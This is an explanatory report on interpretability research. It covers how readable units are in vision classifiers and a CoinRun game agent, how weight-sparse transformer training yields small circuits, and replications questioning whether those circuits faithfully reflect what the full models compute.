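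Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every network tested. With feature visualisations, scores tended to fall as classification accuracy rose. Robust ResNet-50, which is trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, scored significantly higher than every network except InceptionV1, but its units still scored much better with photographs.

The study can rule out a large benefit from size, but not a small one. Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of at least 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and chose the number of units needed to detect it. The range of sizes is also limited, since the largest network has only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Much larger vision networks existed by 2023, but the weights of the largest were not public.

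### How much does a score of 80% mean?

The task was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from the extremes of a unit's activations. The researchers repeated it for ResNet-50 and its Clip version with less extreme photographs. The "medium" task used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, with a similar change at the low end. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualisations they fell to close to 50%. The "hard" and "very hard" tasks, which used the 95th and 85th percentiles, lowered the scores further.

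Units that scored high in the easy version did not necessarily score high in the harder ones. People could often recognise what a unit responds to most strongly without understanding its more ordinary activations. The work on the curve detector similarly found that only strong activations were easy to label.

A network's average score can also hide differences between its layers. In the two CLIP networks, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in early layers. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset may make later layers more readable while making early ones less so. A researcher who plans to study only the last few layers might therefore reach a different conclusion than one who relies on the overall score.

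They also checked whether units that are active on few inputs are easier to understand, since each might respond to one very particular feature. They found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how easy it is to understand. This result applies only to activation sparsity. All nine networks are dense, so the study doesn't cover pruned image classifiers.

Like any score for single units, this one leaves out how the units combine. Suppose two networks both score 80%, but a typical unit depends on ten earlier units in the first network and 500 in the second. Tracing a circuit would take far more work in the second. The score can also miss features that a network spreads across several units, as InceptionV1 does with some curve features.

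The 2017 project *Network Dissection* ranked networks differently. It scored them by how well their units match visual concepts that people have labelled, such as objects, parts and textures. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet, the oldest of the four. InceptionV1's lead therefore depends on the measure. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a unit can match a labelled concept better than chance and still confuse a person who sees its top images.

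### Replacing people with an automated score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 units and that running their test on all of them would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated scores and check them against human answers. A cheap automated score could also be used in training to optimize a network for readability as well as accuracy.

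*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) proposes an automated score for how interpretable a unit is and validates it against a large set of human judgements. It also looks for meaningful combinations of units that a test of single neurons would miss. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts the example images for a unit into numerical representations of their meaning. It uses these to calculate how polysemantic the unit is and how easy it is to see a common theme in its examples. User studies compared these measures with people's judgements.

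An automated score has the same limits as the human task it imitates. If it is trained on tests that use only extreme images, a high score will be weak evidence about a unit's ordinary behaviour. Optimising a network for the score could make this worse, because training might make a unit's top images clearer but not the rest of its activations.

### A game agent simplified for analysis

The nine classifiers were existing designs that their developers had not made for interpretability. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) changed a network's architecture to make it easier to analyse. Their network plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The network sees one 64 × 64 image at a time, chooses an action and estimates its chance of success.

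Hilton and colleagues started from IMPALA, a standard design, and cut its convolutional layers from 12 to 5. They removed the residual connections, so all information has to pass through every layer, and replaced one pooling operation (a way of shrinking the image between layers) with a smoother one. Based on the published layer sizes, the resulting network has about 360,000 parameters, assuming the convolutions preserve the image's dimensions. It failed only about 1 level in 200.

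The researchers thought having fewer convolutional layers helped most. Features for objects such as coins and buzzsaws ended up mostly in the third layer, instead of being spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features. This is an impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison. The new network was also smaller than the original, so the benefit could come from its size, its shape or both.

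To test their labels, the researchers identified the combination of channels that responds to buzzsaws and changed the next layer's weights to ignore it. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit therefore had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, which means that the network also detects them in some way the researchers had not found.

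### Do readable features need diverse training data?

The object features appeared only when the network trained on many different levels. To measure this, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its influence on the predicted chance of success made sense. The table shows the average result for each set.

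| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. A network trained on only 100 levels could apparently memorise how long each one lasts, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. Memorisation fails on new levels, where the network needs to recognise coins and enemies.

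The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain the pattern: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has simple rules and few visual patterns. In line with the hypothesis, the researchers found readable features for objects, but the earliest layers seemed to contain memorised colour arrangements, and the later layers contained mixtures that were hard to decipher.

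The judgements are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers didn't know the number of training levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the network's predictions. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could exaggerate it. Even so, these problems can't easily explain the difference between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, since the lowest rating at 30,000 is more than three times the highest at 1,000.

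Feature visualisation posed a harder problem for the hypothesis, because it produced only featureless clouds of colour for the layers beyond the first. If a lack of visual variety was the cause, adding variety should have helped. Hilton and colleagues retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and tried adding noise to the images, but the visualisations did not improve. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and suggest that variety may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it, since simple visual shortcuts could still solve the game with the new graphics.

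### Separating size, architecture and data

The CoinRun experiment is the clearest evidence here that a single factor affects readability, because the number of training levels changed while the architecture stayed the same. More data may help only while a network can still rely on memorisation, which could reconcile this result with the nine-network study, where 400 times as much data made no practical difference to the average score. ImageNet is already varied enough for networks to classify many new photographs correctly. In CoinRun, the ratings also stopped rising between 30,000 and 100,000 levels, by which point the networks could complete nearly all new levels.

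The effect of architecture is less certain. ConvNeXt-B and the ViT networks may have scored lower because of their design, their size or the way they were trained. At least some features do not depend on a particular architecture. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

The nine-network study comes closest to isolating size when it compares ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50, which has the same basic design but more channels. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference in how clear the two networks' single units were. A small classifier's main advantage is therefore that it has fewer units and connections to study, not that each unit is easier to understand.

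## Does training a network with few connections give readable circuits?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with many neurons but forced almost all weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to at most a few dozen others instead of thousands. They expected each neuron would then tend to do one simple job, so an analyst could follow a computation from neuron to neuron.

### How the training works

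The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. They were trained on Python code written by larger language models. Some of this code is especially simple and repetitive, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make interesting circuits appear in small models.

Training starts with a dense model. At each step, the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly. The training program then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 and the limit was two, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still updates it, and a large enough update puts it among the largest in its matrix.

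In most runs, the limit on the number of nonzero weights (L<sub>0</sub>) falls linearly over the first half of training and then stays constant. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to be dead (never activating).

A similar rule applies to activations. Wherever the model reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes its neurons, it keeps the largest quarter and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this mild limit helped, but that a much stricter one made the models worse for the same circuit size.

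One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense by design. It adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. An analyst can read it directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### How a learned mask finds the circuit

In each of the 20 Python tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it has to close a list with one bracket or two. In another, it has to continue a line with "in" or a colon, depending on whether the line began a "for" loop or a "while" loop.

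To find the circuit for a task, a second training procedure leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number between −1 and 1 for every node. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node's activation stays frozen at its average. The procedure minimises

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c sets the price of a node. If c is 0.0001, deleting 100 nodes is worthwhile as long as the loss rises by less than 0.01.

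An on-off switch is hard to train because a small change in the number that controls it usually has no effect. The procedure therefore treats the switch as a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating updates. A final search adjusts the number of nodes until the loss just reaches the target of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69.

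The same mask applies to every example and every position in the text, so the circuit has to work for the whole task, not just one prompt. This search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated importance. It also took a lot of computation, because Gao and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for each model and task.

### A circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the task, the opening mark always directly follows an opening parenthesis, and the model treats the two characters as one token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the mechanism in four steps.

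First, the two kinds of opening token activate different residual channels. Two neurons in the earliest MLP layer then combine those channels. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other distinguishes the kinds by its sign. With the activations simplified to 1, 0 and −1, they are:

| Neuron | Double quote | Single quote | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
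| Quote type classifier | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An attention head in layer 10 copies the quote type to the last token. A head computes a key and a value at each position, and a query at the position receiving information. The product of the query and each key is the score for that key's position. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this head, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the quote type classifier. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to positions where the detector is active.

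Suppose the opening token gets a score of 5 and the 20 tokens after it get 0. (These numbers are invented.) The share of the opening token is

e<sup>5</sup> / (e<sup>5</sup> + 20) = 148 / 168 = 88%.

The head then outputs 0.88 for a double quote and −0.88 for a single quote. In the last step, a positive output makes a double closing quote more likely, and a negative output makes a single closing quote more likely.

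The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's summary lists only nine parts: five residual channels, the two neurons, one channel for the query and key, and one for the value. The node count is presumably higher because Gao and colleagues count reading from a residual channel and writing to it as separate nodes.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the network, of which the circuit uses 9. An analyst who found these four parts without knowing the task would have only 32 other edges to consider, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without examples of the task. Some of the circuit's nodes also have the same meaning outside this task. The channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside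 strings throughout the training data. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is unusually clear, and other nodes have additional meanings.

### A circuit that counts brackets

Gao and colleagues studied a different sparse model on the bracket task, in which the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket activates three residual channels, which a layer 2 attention head adds together in a single value channel. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends almost equally to every position and outputs the average of the value channel over the text so far.

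In a simplified version, the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A flat list that has reached 20 tokens contains one opening bracket, so the average over its tokens is 0.05. A nested list such as `[[4, 2], [3, 1` contains three, so its average at the same length is 0.15. The model writes this average into a residual channel as a measure of nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 turns that measure into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and compares the resulting score with the fixed score of an attention sink, which absorbs attention without passing anything on. Suppose the score is 60 times the depth, the sink's score is 6, and there is only one other position to attend to. The flat list scores 3, so the head gives that position about 5% of its attention and outputs almost nothing. The nested list scores 9, which raises the share to about 95%, and the strong output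 makes the model write two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues also used the averaging in layer 2 to predict which inputs the model would get wrong.

In this form the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it took more manual simplification than the string circuit. For example, attention layer 3 largely repeats the depth signal from layer 2, so the researchers removed the layer 3 signal and scaled up the layer 2 signal. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. As a check, they replaced the layer 3 signal with a multiple of the layer 2 signal plus a constant. This raised the model's loss over its training data by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 signal to zero.

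The bracket circuit is also much less isolated from the rest of the model. Its channels have 283 edges to the network, and 59 units left out of the simplified account add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, falls in between. Its seven attention channels have 100 edges. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers describe this circuit as only partially interpretable.

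### What is 16 times smaller?

For their main result, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one of about the same pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary training text. They pruned both models for every task at a range of target losses. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given target loss.

The figure is a count of edges, although the pruning deletes nodes. It is a geometric mean over the tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505.

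Measuring circuit size by counting edges favours sparse models to some extent by construction. If a circuit in a dense model has ten channels feeding ten neurons, it has 100 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads only two of the ten channels, the same 20 nodes have 20 edges, a fifth as many. Having fewer edges still helps an analyst who has to read the connections, but a sparse circuit with one sixteenth as many edges need not have one sixteenth as many nodes.

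A replication that measured circuit size in nodes found a less consistent advantage. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks in English. On the two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, one sparse model had no advantage and the others had a smaller one. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differed in their number of nonzero weights and Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average. He accepts that the circuits look interpretable but doubts that they match what the full models compute.

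Besides circuit size, tests of single weights also provide evidence that sparse training helps. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran such tests without choosing a task. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A good rule should identify both where the weight matters and where it doesn't.

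For example, suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only elsewhere reduces the increase to 0.009, that recovers 10%. The rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

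| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. The share of explainable weights is over six times as large in the sparse one. But even in the code model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no short rule that held up on new text. Those weights may have several uses, or uses too complicated for a short rule. The test also identifies only when a weight matters, so a rule that passes doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the calculation.

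### More neurons, fewer connections

If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable, which Gao and colleagues measured by pretraining loss. A researcher who wants more readable circuits in a model of a given size therefore has to accept worse predictions.

Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten weights per neuron. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, the same 10,000 weights average 2.5 per neuron, so the average neuron has fewer connections to read.

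The wider layer can also do more, because training has more places to put the weights. Specifying which 10,000 of the 1 million possible connections are nonzero takes about 81,000 bits, compared with about 121,000 bits for the wider layer, which has 16 million possible connections. The choice of connections is information that the model can use. A wider model can also always reproduce the narrower one by leaving its extra neurons unused.

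This conflicts with the advice to pick a small model. The wider layer has four times as many neurons and, counting zeros, 16 times as many parameters, yet the circuits in such models tend to be smaller. A narrow model has to fit its features into fewer neurons, which encourages superposition. Small size does help if it means few nonzero weights. Many neurons and few connections are therefore the better combination for a readable circuit, at least in models that a researcher can afford to train.

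Gao and colleagues also tested how well circuits performed when each activation could take only two values. A feature that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. More total parameters tended to help here too, but for a fixed total, this simplification worked better with more nonzero weights. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a model with extremely few connections may convey more information through the strength of its activations, as the bracket circuit does with nesting depth.

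Longer training doesn't improve both properties either. With more training data, the models' predictions improved, but their circuits generally became larger.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. This is because graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these models are scattered across each matrix. A program that skips the zeros therefore can't efficiently use the hardware built for multiplying blocks. On the H100, a widely used GPU, that hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

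Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros saves computing time once fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but they couldn't use that shortcut in training. Choosing which weights to keep still requires computing an update for every weight, including those at zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The gradual tightening adds computation because the model is far denser than its final form for much of training. Many neurons also end up dead despite the rule about four weights, and the computing used on them is wasted.

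Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They still call this a challenge in the abstract of the version they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and Barez and colleagues also call it a challenge in their survey. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion parameters in total, and the training program has to store and update most of them.

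Researchers can train larger sparse models if they accept milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same rule of keeping the largest weights to a model with about 416 million parameters that learns to choose steps in formal mathematical proofs. Its sparsest version sets 90% of the weights to zero, leaving roughly 42 million. The proportion left is a hundred times that in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that a model this large can have circuits as clean as the string circuit.

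In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train the most capable models directly with this method. They would like to build sparse models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to study. To avoid the extra compute, OpenAI suggests training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Drori's version of the training code ran about three times as fast in his tests, which is useful but small compared with the hundredfold increase in compute.

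### Cheaper ways to get sparsity

Starting from a trained dense model can save much more. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with two sparse matrices, A and B, whose product is close to W. This inserts a row of intermediate units between the inputs and outputs. If one such unit connects to three inputs and four outputs, its seven weights replace twelve direct connections. The researchers choose the weights to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, then treat the intermediate units as the nodes of a circuit.

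They tested this by replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and comparing the result with a sparse model they trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method.

| | Sparse factors | Sparse factors, fine-tuned | Sparse training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text used | 4.19 million | 20.6 million | 2,884 million |
| Nonzero weights | 26.77 million | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
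| Loss | 3.90 | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The small errors from 48 approximate matrices added up, so the factors alone gave a poor loss. Fine-tuning their nonzero values corrected this without adding any connections, and the whole process used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch. On two of four tasks, the circuits in the fine-tuned factorised model and the sparsely trained model were roughly similar in size. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the sparsely trained model hardly changed performance or improved it, so the search had not found parts that the model needed. Deleting circuits from the factorised model impaired performance on all four tasks.

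This comparison tests the method of Gao and colleagues under conditions quite different from their own. About 32% of the weights are nonzero instead of 0.1%, there is no limit on activations, and the circuits come from ranking units by estimated importance, which Gao and colleagues found much worse than learned masks. The token count also excludes GPT-2's original training text. A researcher who already has a dense model saves nearly all of the training compute, but the result doesn't show that factorisation can produce circuits as small as those from extreme weight sparsity.

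The links that attention makes between positions in the text are another kind of connection that can be removed. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every such link in a trained model, then fine-tune the model to close as many gates as it can without exceeding a fixed loss. The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is below this limit and falls while it is above.

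GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a task that required GPT-2 to repeat a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads were enough to account for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those of the original models.

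OLMo-7B is far larger than any model that Gao and colleagues trained. An analyst can see which positions exchange information, and through which heads, but the weights stay dense, so each head and MLP is as tangled inside as before. Draye and colleagues caution against treating these sparse circuits as complete explanations.

Another approach is to leave the weights dense and limit the activations much more strictly. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Their main model has five MLP layers of 8,192 neurons each, but only 8 in each layer can be active for any token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5%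 for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Width alone therefore accounts for little of the improvement.

The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave its next token, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These counts aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each circuit here covers a single prompt and leaves all attention heads in place.

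Korznikov and colleagues also found that width can make up for sparsity. They trained 35 models with different widths M and numbers of active neurons K, and the losses roughly followed the formula

loss = 1.696 × M<sup>−0.038</sup> × K<sup>−0.015</sup>.

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the MLP layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. As with sparse weights, when two models are equally capable, the one with more neurons is more readable. But up to 23% of the neurons in the widest models were dead, so some of the added width was wasted.

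## Do the circuits found in sparse networks show what the networks compute?

A circuit can give the right answers on a task without working the way the network does. The researcher Georg Lange uses multiplication as an example. One model might compute 12 × 34 by adding 34 twelves, and another by long multiplication. Both would give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so comparing their answers would not distinguish them.

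A circuit is faithful only if its parts compute the same thing in the full network as they do in the circuit alone. A circuit can be unfaithful even if it is both sufficient for a task (the network can perform the task without everything else) and necessary for it (the network fails without the circuit).

Researchers don't always use "faithful" this way. According to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prior work measures faithfulness by how well a circuit replicates the full model's performance, which is closer to sufficiency. Even that is hard to measure, because the score changes with the ablation method.

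### The evidence for the original circuits

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. When they froze every node outside the circuit at its average, the model still reached the target loss. When they froze only the few nodes in the circuit, performance collapsed. In the sufficiency test, the pruned models were often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the final scores to reduce the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is principled.

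Mean ablation assumes that a deleted node contributes only a constant to the task. Gao and colleagues take that constant from ordinary training text rather than from the task's prompts. This makes the test stricter in one respect than patching between paired prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching has no effect on the nodes that copy the name and would leave them out of the circuit. Mean ablation fixes those nodes at a value unrelated to the name, so the search has to keep them.

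Freezing thousands of nodes at once can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for nodes deleted at random, but pruning searches an enormous number of possible deletions for those that give a low loss, so it may well find the rare ones that help.

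They accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two conditions. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and any supposedly irrelevant node must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text. The circuits meet the first condition only on some tasks. In early experiments, the second condition was much harder to satisfy than the mean ablation test.

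Their best evidence for faithfulness comes from the bracket circuit, which averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A nested list with three opening brackets has an average of 3/20 = 0.15 at 20 tokens but only 3/60 = 0.05 at 60. A flat list with one opening bracket also has an average of 0.05 at 20 tokens, so the model should mistake the long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake, and its errors track the activation of the channel that holds the average. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list should raise the average, and they do cause the model to close two lists instead of one. Long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability.

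### What the replication found

Jacob Drori posted his replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, on LessWrong on 9 February 2026. He mostly reproduced the smaller circuits and could follow how they worked. He also compared the circuits with the full models they came from and found four kinds of problem.

The first test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model picks the right pronoun in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori changed the correct answer to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Part of the nonsense circuit may be genuine, since the model does represent the gender of a name. But there is no reason for the model to use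 gender to choose between "is" and "when", so the pruning must have created that link.

Drori also found a circuit that uses the same attention head as the full model, but in a different way. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Deleting the head would probably damage the full model too, so a test of necessity could easily miss the difference.

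Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One is positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit. That could just be a shift in its baseline, because its value is higher for male names in both. Two other cases are harder to explain this way. In a circuit for a second pronoun task, a node's activation at the last token indicates the gender of the first person in the sentence, but in the full model its activation there doesn't depend on that person's name. In a circuit that tells questions from statements, a node detects questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

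The last test asked whether circuits behave like the full model on slightly different prompts. In the second pronoun task, the pronoun refers to the first person, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so two rules give the right answer:

- use the gender of the first name
- use the opposite of the second name's gender.

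If the second person is Alex instead of Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the two people's genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must rely largely on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they had kept only the second rule.

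The full model might use both rules, since it does somewhat better when they agree. A circuit for the second rule would then be a real part of the model but would badly misrepresent the whole model. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would rule out such circuits in this case, but in general a researcher has to think of the alternative rule beforehand.

### How pruning can find a circuit the model does not use

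Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose many nodes together add 10 in the direction of the right answer, and the total activation has size 20. After rescaling, the right answer's share is 0.5. If pruning leaves nodes that add only 1, but also shrinks the total to 2, the share is still 0.5. The pruned circuit therefore looks sufficient, although it contains only a tenth of the original signal.

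To close this loophole, Drori saved the scaling factors from the full model and used them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger for the same loss, but not reliably more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels behaved more like the full model than before, while those from a model with 1,024 channels behaved less like it. Drori warns that either result could be due to a lucky or unlucky choice of settings, because all 100 runs for a given model used the same ones. The models of Gao and colleagues also normalise their activations, so their pruning may have the same loophole.

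A commenter who had seen similar problems in other work suggested a second cause: the effects of deletions can cancel out. Suppose deleting node P lowers the right answer's score by 3 and deleting node Q raises it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for small circuits discards them, even though the model uses both. The commenter's remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete, to make the loss as high as possible. Here it would delete only P, and the drop of 3 would show that the circuit is incomplete. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to break faithful circuits too. The commenter's team makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of text.

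Drori had also cited earlier research in which similar searches found parts of untrained, random networks that did well on vision tasks. Another commenter replied that someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that a screw's shape is still informative about its purpose. The reply is fair, because success on a random network shows that the search can produce false circuits, not that every circuit it finds is false.

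### Does the criticism apply to the original circuits?

An important difference from the original circuits is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits than freezing them at their average. A commenter was surprised, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour "very crisp".

The value used to replace a node's activation can change the conclusion. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post about a different model, describes a case in which the two methods gave different answers about whether a single attention head drives a feature. Weight-sparse models also have sparse activations, so zero is a fairly ordinary value for many of their nodes, but it would still be unusual for a node that is nearly always active.

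Drori's tests show that a low task loss and a readable diagram don't establish that a circuit is right. The original string and bracket circuits also came from a search for few nodes and a low loss. The tests don't show that these circuits are wrong, because mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, as Drori concedes. Such circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name, far more than he had hoped. The bracket circuit has better support because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

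### Testing one weight at a time

The July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids this kind of search. They delete one weight and leave the rest of the model intact, so no other deletions can cancel the effect.

For each weight, their automated pipeline selects the positions in a text that account for 90% of the change in the model's predictions. It gives these positions, with eight tokens of context on each side, to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight in the code model, the rule that worked checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

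The pipeline combines the two restoration tests, where the rule is true and where it is false, into a single score:

score = min(share recovered where true, 1 − share recovered where false).

A rule that is true at a random 30% of positions would recover about 30% of the damage there and 70% elsewhere, for a score of 0.3. No rule may apply to more than half of the text, so random rules should score at most about 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.75.

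Among the weights whose deletion does the most damage, raising the average loss by at least 0.0001, up to 20–30% in the sparse models had a rule that held up on new text, compared with 0–3% in the dense models. The dense figure is based on few weights, because Drori's dense model has hardly any in this range and the sample from Pythia-70m had none.

The percentages depend on how strict the test is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the study's abstract for ICML 2026, gives 17–35% of all nonzero weights for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the pass rates on a single new piece of text. Requiring a rule to hold reliably across ten pieces lowers the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, because hardly any weights in the dense models pass. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by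 up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

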